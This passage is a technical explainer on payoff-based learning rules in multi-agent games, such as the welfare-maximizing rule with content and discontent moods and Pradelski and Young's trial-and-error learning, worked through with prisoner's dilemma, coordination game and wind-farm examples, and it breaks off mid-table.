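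- **From one settled state to another: at least c.** This also takes at least one experiment.

To build a tree rooted at the settled state for a, draw an arrow from each of the other N − 1 settled states to D, and one arrow from D to a. The total resistance is

c(N − 1) + n − W(a).

A tree that uses direct moves between settled states can't have a lower resistance. Each settled state other than the root needs an outgoing arrow, and the experiments on these arrows contribute at least c(N − 1). The tree also has a path from D to the root. Every agent is discontent at the start of that path and content with payoff Uᵢ(a) at the end, so it must accept that payoff along the way. These acceptances contribute another n − W(a). They are separate events from the experiments, so the two resistances add.

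The stochastic potential of a settled state is therefore c(N − 1) + n − W(a), which is lowest where W is highest. A tree rooted at D must have an arrow out of each of the N settled states, so its resistance is at least cN. D is therefore ruled out if c exceeds n − W(a) at the best joint action.

A designer who doesn't know the highest welfare can set c = n. This is large enough because interdependence rules out a game in which all payoffs are zero, so the highest welfare is positive. The 2011 paper's rule requires c to be greater than n, but its example uses c = n = 2. Shah and Marden allow c ≥ n when they restate the rule.

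The settled states all have the same resistance to leaving, so selection depends on how easily agents enter each one. In the earlier coordination game, by contrast, agents using log-linear learning spent more time at the worse equilibrium because they left it less often.

### A prisoner's dilemma

A later draft of the paper illustrates the theorem with the following prisoner's dilemma. (The draft's own payoff table has a misprint, 5/4 in place of one of the 4/5s, which would break the rule that payoffs are below 1.)

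| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 4/5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 4/5, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, (B, B) is the only Nash equilibrium. With c = 2 and four joint actions, each settled state has a stochastic potential of 2 × 3 + 2 − W(a):

| State | Welfare | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Settled at (A, A) | 1.5 | 6.5 |
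| Settled at (A, B) or (B, A) | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Settled at (B, B) | 0.67 | 7.33 |
| All discontent | – | 8 |

The joint action (A, A) has the lowest stochastic potential, so the agents mostly cooperate when the noise is small, although either could gain by switching to B.

Such a gain doesn't last. Suppose that ε = 0.001 and the agents are settled at (A, A). About once in a million rounds, agent 1 tries B. Its payoff rises to 4/5, which it accepts a quarter of the time. But agent 2's payoff drops to 0, so agent 2 almost always becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. As soon as agent 2 picks B, agent 1's payoff falls to 1/3, and agent 1 becomes discontent 99% of the time. Both agents now choose at random. Whenever they play (A, A), both accept with probability 3.2%, compared with 0.025% when they play (A, B) or (B, A), and 0.01% when they play (B, B), so they are very likely to settle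 at (A, A) again.

According to the folk theorem of repeated games, agents can also sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who stops cooperating. Marden and colleagues point out that to do this, agents must observe what the others do, which the welfare-maximizing rule doesn't require.

The stochastic potentials also give a rough estimate of the time spent at (A, A). Compared with (A, A), each of the two unequal joint actions gets a share of about ε^0.7, and (B, B) gets about ε^0.83. In this game, the constant factors in front of these powers become equal as ε goes to zero. The chain has only 16 states, so the exact shares are also easy to compute:

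| ε | Estimated share settled at (A, A) | Exact share | Average welfare | Average stay in a settled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 37% | 1.03 | 50 rounds |
| 0.01 | 91% | 84% | 1.38 | 5,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 98% | 97% | 1.48 | 500,000 rounds |

The estimate is good at ε = 0.001 but much too optimistic at ε = 0.1, where agents often accept poor payoffs before everyone has become discontent. For example, an agent that switches from A to B accepts its payoff of 4/5 with probability 63%. The other agent then starts choosing at random, and if it picks B as well, both may accept their payoffs of 1/3. In that case, play has moved from (A, A) to (B, B) without passing through D. Average welfare at ε = 0.1 is 1.03, not much above the 0.94 the agents would get by always choosing at random.

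The smaller the welfare gap between the best joint action and the others, the smaller the noise has to be. The prisoner's dilemma in the 2011 paper has payoffs of 1/2, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so welfare is 1 at the best joint action and 2/3 at all the others. With a gap of only 1/3, the estimated share of the best joint action at ε = 0.001 is 77% instead of 98%.

### Small noise in practice

With more agents, it can be hard to find a noise level that works. Kiremitci and colleagues tested the rule on a game with ten agents, two actions each and random payoffs. They tried values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.5 and ran up to 10¹⁰ rounds. Even at the best of these noise levels, the agents spent almost no time at the optimum, and average welfare was about 11% below the maximum.

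The theorem is correct, but its limit is hard to approach in practice in a game of this size. Suppose c = 10, the smallest value that Shah and Marden's version allows for ten agents. At ε = 0.1, a content agent experiments only once in 10¹⁰ rounds on average, so play hardly ever leaves a settled state, good or bad. At ε = 0.5, it experiments about once in a thousand rounds, but a joint action whose welfare is lower by 1 still gets roughly half the weight of the best one, and there are 1,023 joint actions besides the best. A later section covers waiting times in more detail.

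The noise can instead start high and decrease gradually. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, derive conditions on the rate of decrease under which the rule converges in probability, so the chance of playing a best joint action goes to 1 over time. This is stronger than the original theorem, under which agents keep leaving the best joint action forever.

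The noise must not fall too quickly, though. If the experiment probabilities ε^c have a finite sum over all rounds, each agent experiments only finitely many times while content, and the group can get stuck at a poor joint action. A simulation in Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2016), *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, used a schedule with a finite sum. Two agents played a game with six joint actions for a million rounds, with c = 2 and a noise level that started at 0.1 and fell by 0.005% per round. The best joint action was still the benchmark in about 97% of rounds, and average welfare was 1.69 out of a possible 1.70.

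This run is limited evidence for the rule. An agent that was content throughout would have experimented only about 100 times on average in the entire run, and less than once after round 50,000, so play hardly changed after that. The run shows that the agents found the best joint action early, but not that they would have returned to it after leaving. A single run also gives little evidence of how often they would get stuck at a worse joint action.

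### Payoffs must be on a common scale

Adding up exponents only makes sense if a unit of payoff means the same for every agent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma from Shah and Marden, each agent gets 0.5 at (A, A) and 0.2 at (B, B). If only one agent plays B, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. The rule selects (A, A), where welfare is 1. But if agent 2 observes only half of its true payoff, the rule maximizes U₁ + U₂/2, which is 0.75 at (A, A) and 0.8 at (B, A). It then selects (B, A), where agent 2 gets nothing. In the other prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3/4 and 4/5, agent 2 would have to observe less than a fifteenth of its true payoff for the rule to switch to (B, A).

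Shah and Marden prove a general version of this result. If one agent accepts with probability ε^(b(1−u)) and the others use a smaller b, the rule maximizes a weighted sum in which that agent's payoff counts for more. A distortion can change the outcome even if it preserves the order of an agent's payoffs. In another of their examples, agent 1 treats payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as if they were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. Its ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the total is now 0.52 at (A, A) and 0.9 at (B, A), so the rule selects (B, A). The distortion would not affect a Nash equilibrium, which depends only on how each agent ranks its own options.

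In a wind farm, this matters when the turbines differ in size. Suppose one turbine can produce up to 2 megawatts and another up to 6. If each controller divides its output by its own turbine's maximum, a megawatt from the small turbine counts three times as much as one from the large turbine, and the rule no longer maximizes total power. Both controllers have to divide by the same number, which must be above 6. Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs is harmless because it changes the welfare of every joint action by the same amount, provided the payoffs stay between 0 and 1.

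The designer must also know in advance how large payoffs can get. Setting the maximum far too high is safe in theory but makes the rule much less practical. Dividing every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with 3/4 and 4/5 by ten would shrink the welfare gap between (A, A) and the unequal joint actions from 0.7 to 0.07. To get the same estimated shares as at ε = 10⁻³, ε would then have to be 10⁻³⁰.

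Since the scale determines what the rule maximizes, a designer can use it to pursue a different goal. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) do this with a related method in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*. Agents exchange content and discontent signals over an unreliable network and look for the best joint action among those close to equilibrium. Each agent first transforms its payoff with an increasing function. The method maximizes the sum of payoffs if agents leave them unchanged, and the product if agents take the logarithm, which favours more equal outcomes. For example, payoffs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a higher sum than payoffs of 0.5 and 0.5 (1.1 against 1.0) but a lower product (0.18 against 0.25).

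### Agents must recognize an unchanged payoff

A content agent is certain to stay content only if it receives exactly its benchmark payoff again. This works in the model because payoffs depend only on the joint action. A real turbine's output also varies with the wind, so its controller would see a slightly different payoff each time. Taupin and colleagues note that agents would mistake this variation for changes in the others' behaviour.

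Small random variation in payoffs would break the rule. Suppose two agents are at (A, A), each earning close to 0.75 with such variation. At ε = 0.001, each agent has only an 18% chance of staying content in the next round, and the chance that both do is 3%. Reducing ε makes them less likely to stay content, because agents then accept less often. At ε = 10⁻⁶, each agent's chance is only 3%.

Taupin and colleagues propose a remedy for a related rule that has two additional moods. Agents keep the same action for a number of rounds, average their payoffs, and sort the averages into bins. They ignore any change of one bin or less. The averaging periods have to get longer as ε gets smaller, because misreadings must remain rare compared with deliberate experiments. By a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of at least 0.05 falls below 0.001 after about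 1,500 rounds. With bins of width 0.05 and an experiment probability of 0.001, each step would therefore take roughly that long. The agents also can't tell apart joint actions whose average welfare is too similar.

Ramesh and colleagues use a simpler remedy that needs no averaging. In their model, random disturbances affect payoffs, and a content agent ignores any payoff change up to a tolerance ρ, the largest difference a disturbance can make. The agents stay settled, but may do so at the wrong joint action, because the rule now selects the joint action with the highest welfare under the most favourable disturbance.

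For instance, suppose two agents always get 0.6 each at joint action X. At Y, they get 0.7 each on good days and 0.4 each on bad days, with both kinds of day equally common. All other joint actions give much less. Average welfare is 1.2 at X and 1.1 at Y. But when discontent agents try Y on a good day, both accept it with probability ε^0.6, compared with ε^0.8 at X. They therefore settle at Y more often when ε is small. Once there, their tolerance of 0.3 stops them from reacting to the bad days. Ramesh and colleagues show that the average welfare of the selected joint action is within nρ of the highest welfare under any disturbance, so little is lost if the disturbances are small.

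A tolerance also makes agents ignore some of the effects that others have on them. If a discontent agent's actions change another agent's payoff by less than ρ, the other agent stays content and never reconsiders. Ramesh and colleagues therefore need a stronger form of interdependence, in which any group that leaves out at least one agent can change an outsider's payoff by more than ρ.

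## Why must the agents be able to affect one another?

Under the welfare-maximizing rule, an agent can detect another agent's discontent only through a change in its own payoff. If a discontent agent can't affect the others' payoffs, they won't react to it, and the group may settle on a joint action that isn't the best one. Interdependence rules this out. Young (2008) defined interdependence in *Learning by Trial and Error* for an earlier rule that also uses moods, and Marden and colleagues adopted it.

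Take any group J that contains at least one agent but not all of them. Write a joint action as (x, y), where x lists the actions of J and y lists everyone else's. A game is interdependent if, for every such group and every joint action, there is an agent i outside J and a different choice x′ for J with

Uᵢ(x′, y) ≠ Uᵢ(x, y).

The condition means that, whatever everyone is currently doing, the members of any group can change some outsider's payoff by changing their own actions. The size and direction of the change don't matter. In a two-agent game, each agent must always be able to change the other's payoff.

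### Which games pass?

A game is always interdependent if it has no payoff ties, meaning that no agent gets the same payoff at two different joint actions. When any member of a group switches actions, the joint action changes, so every outsider's payoff changes too. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have no ties with probability one, so in this mathematical sense almost every game is interdependent. But real payoffs aren't drawn at random, and they can have ties. For example, if two turbines are too far apart to affect each other, each has the same output whatever the other does.

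Many games with ties are interdependent too. Pradelski and Young give the example of drivers who are free to choose any route. A driver who changes route doesn't affect people on completely different roads, so there are many ties. But any group of drivers can change an outsider's travel time by switching to a road the outsider is using, or by leaving it if they are already on it. This argument holds only if every additional car slows a road down. In the earlier example with a narrow road and a long road, the long road always took 5 hours. Neither driver can change the other's travel time on that road, so the game isn't interdependent.

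Two wind farms in different countries fail the test as well, because the turbines in one farm can't affect any turbine in the other. So does a single row of turbines facing the wind. The wake of the last turbine reaches nobody, so this turbine, taken as a group of one, can't change anyone's payoff. Menon and Baras (2013), in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, point out that wind farms need not be interdependent. (An agent that never changes its action can also break the condition, as a later section discusses.)

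With ten agents, there are 1,022 groups to check at every joint action. Menon and Baras use a simpler test, based on a graph with an arrow from agent j to agent i if j can change i's payoff by moving alone. The graph is "strongly connected" if you can get from any agent to any other by following arrows. A game whose graph is strongly connected at every joint action is interdependent, because at least one arrow leads out of every group. Some interdependent games fail this test, since a group may be able to affect an outsider only if several members move together.

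### How discontent spreads

Without noise, discontent agents never become content and content agents never experiment. Suppose some agents are discontent and the rest are content.

1. The content agents repeat their benchmark actions. The discontent agents choose at random, so every combination of their actions has a positive probability in every round.
2. By interdependence, two of these combinations give some content agent j different payoffs. At most one of those payoffs can equal j's benchmark payoff.
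3. Sooner or later, the discontent agents play a combination that gives j a payoff other than its benchmark. Without noise, j then becomes discontent for certain.
4. There is now at least one more discontent agent, and the argument starts again. After at most n − 1 repetitions, everyone is discontent.

The argument also covers states in which all agents are content but one agent's benchmark payoff differs from what it earns when everyone plays their benchmark actions. That agent becomes discontent in the next round, and its discontent then spreads. The noise-free process can therefore end up only in a settled state or in D, the class in which everyone is discontent.

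The spread of discontent doesn't depend on rare events, so it stays fast when ε is small. If only one of a discontent turbine's five settings would change its neighbour's output, the turbine takes five rounds on average to pick it.

Under Pradelski and Young's rule, agents become discontent only after their payoff drops, so the proof needs an extra step when a discontent agent's new action raises a second agent's payoff. The second agent first adopts the higher payoff as its benchmark. When the discontent agent returns to its old action, the second agent's payoff falls below that benchmark, and the second agent becomes discontent too.

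### A game in which the rule fails

Marden and colleagues give a counterexample in a later draft of their paper:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| Row plays B | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The row agent gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column agent does. The column agent's payoff depends on both actions. Welfare is 1 at (B, B) and 3/4 at (A, A), so (B, B) is efficient, but the stochastically stable state is (A, A).

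In an interdependent game with four joint actions, the noise-free process has five recurrence classes, which are the four settled states and D. Here there are two more, in which the column agent is discontent and the row agent is content with A in one and B in the other. However long the column agent tries out its actions, the row agent's payoff doesn't change, so neither of these partly settled classes leads to D.

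A tree now has six arrows instead of four. Leaving a settled state still has resistance c, but the agents can leave D one at a time:

- From D, the row agent can accept A, with resistance 1/2, or B, with resistance 3/4.
- If the row agent is content with A, the column agent can accept A, with resistance 3/4, or B, with resistance 1.
- If the row agent is content with B, the column agent can accept A, with resistance 1, or B, with resistance 1/4.

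In the minimum-resistance tree rooted at (A, A), the path from D passes through the class in which the row agent is content with A, for a resistance of 1/2 + 3/4. The lowest-resistance arrow out of the other partly settled class adds 1/4, and the three other settled states add 3c, so the total is 3c + 3/2. For (B, B), the path from D has resistance 3/4 + 1/4 and the arrow out of the other partly settled class adds 3/4, so the total is 3c + 7/4. The table below gives the stochastic potentials for c = 2. Its third column shows the values from the formula for interdependent games, c(N − 1) + n − W(a).

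| Settled at | Welfare | Formula for interdependent games | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.75 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| (A, B) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.75 |
| (B, A) | 0.25 | 7.75 | 8.5 |
| (B, B) | 1 | 7 | 7.75 |

The three remaining classes have values of at least 8.75. In this game, the row agent's acceptance lasts even if the column agent is unhappy with the result, so the sum of their payoffs no longer decides the outcome. The row agent accepts A more readily than B, and the column agent then chooses between 1/4 and 0.

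The row agent behaves as it would alone, so its mood and benchmark form their own small Markov chain, which is easy to solve. Reducing the noise makes the outcome worse, because the row agent plays A about 85% of the time at ε = 0.001 and about 99% of the time at ε = 10⁻⁸.

A tiny change in the payoffs would reverse the result. If the row agent got an extra 0.001 whenever the column agent played B, the game would be interdependent and (B, B) would be stochastically stable. The extra payoff is far too small to make B attractive to the row agent, but it lets the row agent notice when the column agent is changing its action, and the row agent can't stay content until the column agent has settled too.

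### When the condition isn't needed

The rule can still work in a game that isn't interdependent. If two groups are separate, the agents in each group respond only to payoffs that their own group determines. Each group's state then follows its own Markov chain, and the long-run share of time spent in a combined state is the product of the two groups' shares. If the agents within each group are interdependent, the rule selects the joint action that maximizes the welfare of that group's members. Total welfare is the sum of the two groups' welfare, so it is also maximized.

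The rule also leads to the best outcome in the game with the narrow road and the long road. Let a driver's payoff be 1 minus a sixth of the travel time in hours, and let c = 2. The same kind of tree calculation gives a stochastic potential of 7.5 for each of the two settled states in which the drivers take different roads, and at least 8 for every other class. A driver on the long road may ignore the other driver's discontent, but this does no harm because the other driver's best option is then the narrow road, which also maximizes the total payoff.

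Log-linear learning doesn't need interdependence at all. The revising agent knows what each of its actions would earn, so nobody has to unsettle it before it reconsiders. If two groups are separate and each has a potential, the potential of the whole game is Φ₁ + Φ₂, and

exp(β(Φ₁ + Φ₂)) = exp(βΦ₁) · exp(βΦ₂).

The Gibbs distribution is therefore a product too, and each group mostly plays the joint actions with the highest potential for that group.

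Log-linear learning still wouldn't solve the counterexample, because the row agent considers only its own payoff and so would choose A over B with odds of exp(β/4). The game also has no potential. Giving both agents a common payoff would fix both problems, but the row agent would then need to know how its choice affects the column agent's payoff.

### No payoff-based rule works in every game

The counterexample also shows that no other payoff-based rule can solve the problem in general. Suppose a completely uncoupled rule led agents to play an efficient joint action most of the time in every game. In the game above, the row agent would have to play B most of the time. In a game with only one agent, who gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, that agent would have to play A most of the time. But both agents see only their own past actions and payoffs, and each action gives the same payoff in both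 games. If they follow the same rule, they must play A equally often, so no such rule exists.

Telling the agents how many of them there are wouldn't help. Suppose the one-agent game is replaced with a two-agent game in which the row agent has the same payoffs as before and the column agent always gets 0. The row agent should now play A, but again it can't tell which game it is in. The proof covers rules that use unlimited memory and computing power, and rules that change over time. It assumes the row agent can't see the column agent's actions. If it could, the column agent might be able to use them to pass on information about its payoffs.

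In a line of turbines, the front turbine is in the position of the row agent. If wakes travel only downwind, its output depends on its own setting alone. A payoff-based rule that finds the best setting for a lone turbine will then also lead the front turbine to maximize its own power, as conventional control already does.

Reaching an equilibrium depends less on interdependence than reaching an efficient outcome does. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, reports that no completely uncoupled rule leads agents to a pure Nash equilibrium most of the time in every game. However, Young's trial-and-error rule does so in every interdependent game that has one, and with two agents it doesn't need interdependence. In the counterexample, (A, A) is the only pure equilibrium, and the row agent can learn to play A by pursuing its own payoff.

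### Can messages replace influence?

Agents learn that one of them is discontent through the effect they have on each other's payoffs. If they can communicate, a message can do this instead. For example, Kiremitci and colleagues describe an earlier wind-farm scheme in which the turbines communicate to learn the farm's total power, so each can determine how its own setting affects the total. Other methods need much less communication.

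Menon and Baras add a one-bit message to the welfare-maximizing rule. After each round, every agent broadcasts 1 if it is content and 0 if it is discontent. A content agent that receives a 0 almost always starts choosing at random, as it would if its own payoff had changed. It ignores the message with a small probability that shrinks as the noise decreases. Agents don't need to know who receives their broadcasts, and they never reveal their actions or payoffs.

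The method requires the influence arrows and communication links together to form a strongly connected graph at every joint action. If the noise also goes to zero slowly enough, the probability that the agents play an optimal joint action goes to 1. The proof that discontent spreads is almost the same as before. At least one arrow or link leads from a discontent agent to a content one, so the discontent agent can either change the other's payoff, if it is an arrow, or send a 0, if it is a link.

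A designer who knows something about which agents affect one another may need very few links. If each turbine in a row of ten always affects the next one, a one-way link from the last turbine to the first completes a loop and makes the graph strongly connected. A designer who doesn't know which turbines affect one another needs at least ten one-way links, because the links alone must connect the turbines. In the counterexample, one link from the column agent to the row agent is enough.

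Menon and Baras simulated a game with three agents who want to minimize their total cost. Agent 3's cost depends only on its own action. It is 0.1 for "high" and 0.25 for "low", but the lowest total, 0.45, requires all three agents to choose "low". Without communication, agent 3 learned to play "high" and the other two adapted, which gave a total of 0.6. After the researchers added a communication link from agent 1 to agent 3, the agents learned to play "low". The runs lasted only 250 rounds, so they illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence of how reliably the method works.

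More influence between agents can make them do worse. In another simulation by Menon and Baras, ten agents were arranged in a circle, and each agent's cost was the average of its own action and those of its nearest neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the agents played the best joint action 94% of the time during runs of about 25,000 rounds. This fell to 62% with two neighbours on each side and 44% with five. Extra communication links helped most when they ran in the opposite direction to the influence, because this created short loops. Menon and Baras left the speed of convergence an open question.

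In the method of Kiremitci and colleagues from the previous section, agents send a 1 to approve a round, and each agent commits to the action it played most often in the rounds that everyone approved. The agents don't need to affect one another's payoffs, so the method works in any finite game with a single best joint action, but every agent must reliably receive every other agent's signals.

In the counterexample with ε = 1/625, the unanimous rounds are distributed as follows:

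| Joint action | Share of unanimous rounds |
|---|---|
| (B, B) | 80.1% |
| (A, A) | 16.0% |
| (A, B) | 3.2% |
| (B, A) | 0.6% |

The row agent finds that it played B in about four out of five unanimous rounds, so it commits to B, although it earned less from B every time. Without the column agent's bits, it would have had no reason to commit to B.

The guarantee concerns regret, the welfare lost compared with playing the best joint action from the start. If ε is small enough and the agents explore for the right number of rounds, expected regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. But the constants can be enormous. In this two-agent game, about one round in 2,000 is unanimous, so 100,000 rounds would give each agent about 50 unanimous rounds to count, but the exploration length in the theorem runs to billions of rounds. A designer also has to know the number of joint actions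 and the gap between the best and second-best welfare to calculate that length.

**Sending tables over a changing network.** Kiremitci and Sayin drop the requirement that every agent hears every other agent directly. An agent's approval bit is useful only together with the round it refers to, since the agents try new actions each time. Agents therefore pass on tables that list, for each agent and each of the last m rounds, whether that agent sent a 1 or a 0 or whether its bit is still missing. An agent merges the tables it receives and keeps an entry only if all the tables that contain it agree. After a delay, it decides by a majority vote over its successive tables whether everyone approved of a given round. (When agents look for the best equilibrium instead of the highest welfare, each "round" becomes a longer phase, in which they also test their other actions.)

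The theorem assumes that each pair of agents has a working link with the same probability p in each round, independently of all other links and rounds. It again gives regret that grows with log T, plus a loss proportional to T if the agents keep testing other actions within each phase. Agents who only want to maximize welfare can skip these tests and avoid that loss.

The exploration time grows in proportion to 1/q², where q is a lower bound on the chance that an agent receives everybody's bit in time:

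q = (1 − (1 − p)^m)^(n−1).

For seven agents and p = 0.2, q is about 0.09 with five-round tables and about 0.51 with ten-round tables. Doubling the length of the tables reduces 1/q² from about 117 to 4. The bound is pessimistic because it counts only direct contact between agents, although bits can also travel through other agents.

In simulations with seven agents and 2,187 joint actions, many pairs of agents were never directly linked, and the existing links failed 10% of the time. With tables covering five phases, the agents did nearly as well as with perfect communication. With three phases, learning was slower and more variable, but average welfare still reached the target. The theorem assumes that every pair has a chance of being linked, so it doesn't cover this network. The simulations therefore suggest that the method works in more cases than the proof covers.

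Kiremitci and Sayin didn't compare their method with rules that use no communication, because a randomly drawn game might not satisfy the conditions those rules require. This isn't a good reason to leave out the welfare-maximizing rule, because the payoffs in the simulated game were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the game was almost certainly interdependent. A comparison could have shown how much the messages help when agents can already affect one another.

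## Can the agents be led to the best equilibrium instead?

The welfare-maximizing rule can settle on a joint action that some agents would rather leave. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8, it selects (A, A), where either agent could gain 0.3 by playing B for one round. This doesn't matter if one company owns all the turbines and programs them to follow the rule, but drivers, firms or devices with different owners might take the gain. A designer may then prefer the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare, since no agent can gain there by changing its own action for one round. Kiremitci and Sayin describe choosing the target as balancing stability and efficiency.

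The welfare lost by choosing the best equilibrium over the best joint action depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only pure equilibrium is (B, B), so welfare is 0.4 instead of 1. In the coordination game with payoffs of 4 and 5, the best equilibrium is also the best joint action, so no welfare is lost.

### Learning to play some equilibrium

Under Young's trial-and-error learning, a payoff-based rule, agents play a pure equilibrium most of the time if experiments are rare enough. An agent that tries a new action and finds it no better (an active error) goes back to its usual action. If its usual action now pays less because another agent has changed actions (a passive error), it waits one round to see if the problem persists, and if so, it starts choosing at random. It later settles on an action with a probability that depends on the payoff but doesn't shrink as the noise does.

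This works in every interdependent game that has a pure equilibrium. In an earlier rule by Young, Marden, Arslan and Shamma, agents have no moods and keep any experimental action that raises their payoff. That rule is guaranteed to work only in games where, from every joint action, some sequence of best replies by one agent at a time leads to a pure equilibrium.

Young's rule isn't designed to reach any particular equilibrium. Talebi simulated it in a game with two pure equilibria, one with payoffs of 2 for each agent and the other with payoffs of 1 and 4, which has the higher welfare. With three formulas for how readily discontent agents settle, the agents spent 53%, 28% and 88% of their equilibrium time at the higher-welfare equilibrium. A designer can therefore use this formula to choose which equilibrium the agents spend more time at.

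### The rule with four moods

Pradelski and Young do this in log-linear trial-and-error learning. Each agent has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods.

A content agent experiments with probability ε. If the experiment raises its payoff by Δu, it adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks with probability ε^G(Δu). Otherwise it keeps the old ones, and it stays content in either case.

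A discontent agent plays a random action every round. After receiving payoff u, it becomes content with probability ε^F(u) and adopts that action and payoff as its benchmarks. Otherwise it stays discontent.

In all other cases, the agent plays its benchmark action and compares its payoff with the benchmark:

| Current mood | Payoff is lower | Payoff is the same | Payoff is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
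| Content | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content, with the higher payoff as benchmark |

Content agents judge an action by how much it improves their payoff, while discontent agents judge it by the payoff itself. Pradelski and Young reason that a discontent agent has usually tried many actions since its last benchmark, so the old payoff has become less relevant.

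The functions F and G are straight lines that slope downwards:

F(u) = φ₂ − φ₁u and G(Δu) = γ₂ − γ₁Δu,

where φ₁ and γ₁ are positive. (These constants have nothing to do with the potential Φ.) They must satisfy

0 < F(u) < 1/(2n) and 0 < G(Δu) < 1/2

for all payoffs and gains that can occur in the game. Agents are therefore much more likely to accept an action than to experiment. With two agents and ε = 0.001, a content agent experiments once in 1,000 rounds, but accepts an improvement at least 3% of the time. A discontent agent accepts its current action at least 18% of the time, whatever it pays.

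### Why equilibria are hard to leave

If all agents are content at a pure equilibrium, a single experiment by one of them has no lasting effect. The experimenter's payoff doesn't rise, so it returns to its benchmark action in the next round. The other agents may have become watchful or hopeful, but their payoffs then return to normal and they become content again with their old benchmarks.

Two experiments can be enough to move the agents out of an equilibrium. If the same agent experiments twice in a row, a watchful agent gets a low payoff for a second time and becomes discontent. By interdependence, its discontent can then spread to everyone without further experiments. Each experiment has probability of order ε, so leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2.

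At any other joint action, some agent can gain by changing only its own action. Let S be the largest such gain. Finding it takes one experiment, which has resistance 1, and accepting it has resistance G(S), so leaving the joint action has resistance 1 + G(S), which is less than 1.5. If no other agent's payoff falls, the agents settle at the new joint action, where welfare is higher. If another agent's payoff does fall, that agent becomes discontent and the discontent spreads.

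The welfare-maximizing rule has no such distinction, because one experiment is enough to upset any settled state, whether it is an equilibrium or not.

### The theorem

For interdependent games, Pradelski and Young prove the following:

1. If the game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium with the highest welfare of all pure equilibria.
2. If it has none, every stochastically stable state maximizes φ₁W − γ₁S, a weighted difference between welfare and the largest gain from moving alone.

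The proof again uses trees. As before, the recurrence classes are the settled states and D, the class in which everyone is discontent. Let R be the resistance of the best tree rooted at D. In this tree, every settled state has an arrow for its easiest exit. To get the best tree rooted at a settled state, remove that state's own arrow and add one from D to the state. All agents must accept their payoffs along the new arrow, which has resistance

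F(U₁(a)) + … + F(Uₙ(a)) = nφ₂ − φ₁W(a).

The stochastic potential of a settled state is therefore

- R − 2 + nφ₂ − φ₁W(a) if a is an equilibrium, and
- R − 1 − γ₂ + γ₁S(a) + nφ₂ − φ₁W(a) if it isn't.

Among equilibria, only the term with W differs, so the one with the highest welfare is selected. Any equilibrium is also selected over any joint action that isn't one, even if the other action has higher welfare. The equilibrium gains more than 1/2 from being harder to leave, and higher welfare can offset less than 1/2 of that, because each of the n agents' F is less than 1/(2n). If there are no equilibria, minimizing the second expression is the same as maximizing φ₁W − γ₁S.

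### A coordination game

Pradelski and Young's main example is the earlier coordination game with all payoffs multiplied by ten:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

Log-linear learning selects (A, A) here, because a single mistake there loses more. Pradelski and Young use F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δu) = 0.5 − 0.01Δu. The moves then have these resistances:

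- **From either equilibrium to D: 2.** At (B, B), for example, agent 1 can experiment with A twice in a row. Agent 2 gets 10 instead of 50 both times and becomes discontent. If it then happens to play A twice, agent 1 becomes discontent too.
- **From D to (B, B): 0.10.** Both agents must accept 50, and F(50) = 0.05.
- **From D to (A, A): 0.12.** Both must accept 40, and F(40) = 0.06.
- **From D to a mismatch: 0.16.** One agent must accept 30 and the other 10.
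- **From a mismatch to (A, A): 1.20.** The agent that gets 10 switches to A and gains 30.
- **From a mismatch to (B, B): 1.30.** The agent that gets 30 switches to B and gains 20.

In the best tree for (B, B), both mismatches lead to (A, A), which leads to D and then to (B, B). Its resistance is 1.20 + 1.20 + 2 + 0.10 = 4.50. The best trees for (A, A) and for either mismatch have higher resistances, 4.52 and 5.36, so (B, B) is stochastically stable. Agents experiment equally often everywhere, so how much they lose by experimenting no longer matters.

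But the margin is only 0.02. The share of (A, A) relative to (B, B) shrinks like ε^0.02, which is still 0.87 at ε = 0.001 and reaches a tenth only at ε = 10⁻⁵⁰. At any practical noise level, constant factors and less direct paths would determine where the agents spend more time. Steeper acceptance functions would widen the margin, but the bounds limit how steep they can be. With payoffs from 10 to 50 and two agents, φ₁ has to be below 0.00625, so the margin can't exceed 0.125. Even then, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁸ for ε^0.125 to reach a tenth, and the agents would stay at an equilibrium for something like 10¹⁶ rounds before leaving it.

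The problem exists in every game. The agents' resistances to acceptance add up to less than 1/2, so differences in welfare can favour one equilibrium over another by a factor of at most ε^(−1/2), ignoring constant factors. At ε = 0.001, that is about 32. Pradelski and Young don't claim that their bounds are the best possible, so it may be possible to improve them.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

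Their other example has no pure equilibrium:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

At each joint action, exactly one agent can gain by moving alone. Write k for the ratio γ₁/φ₁. The selected joint action is then the one with the highest W − kS:

| Joint action | Welfare W | Who gains by moving | Largest gain S | W − kS |
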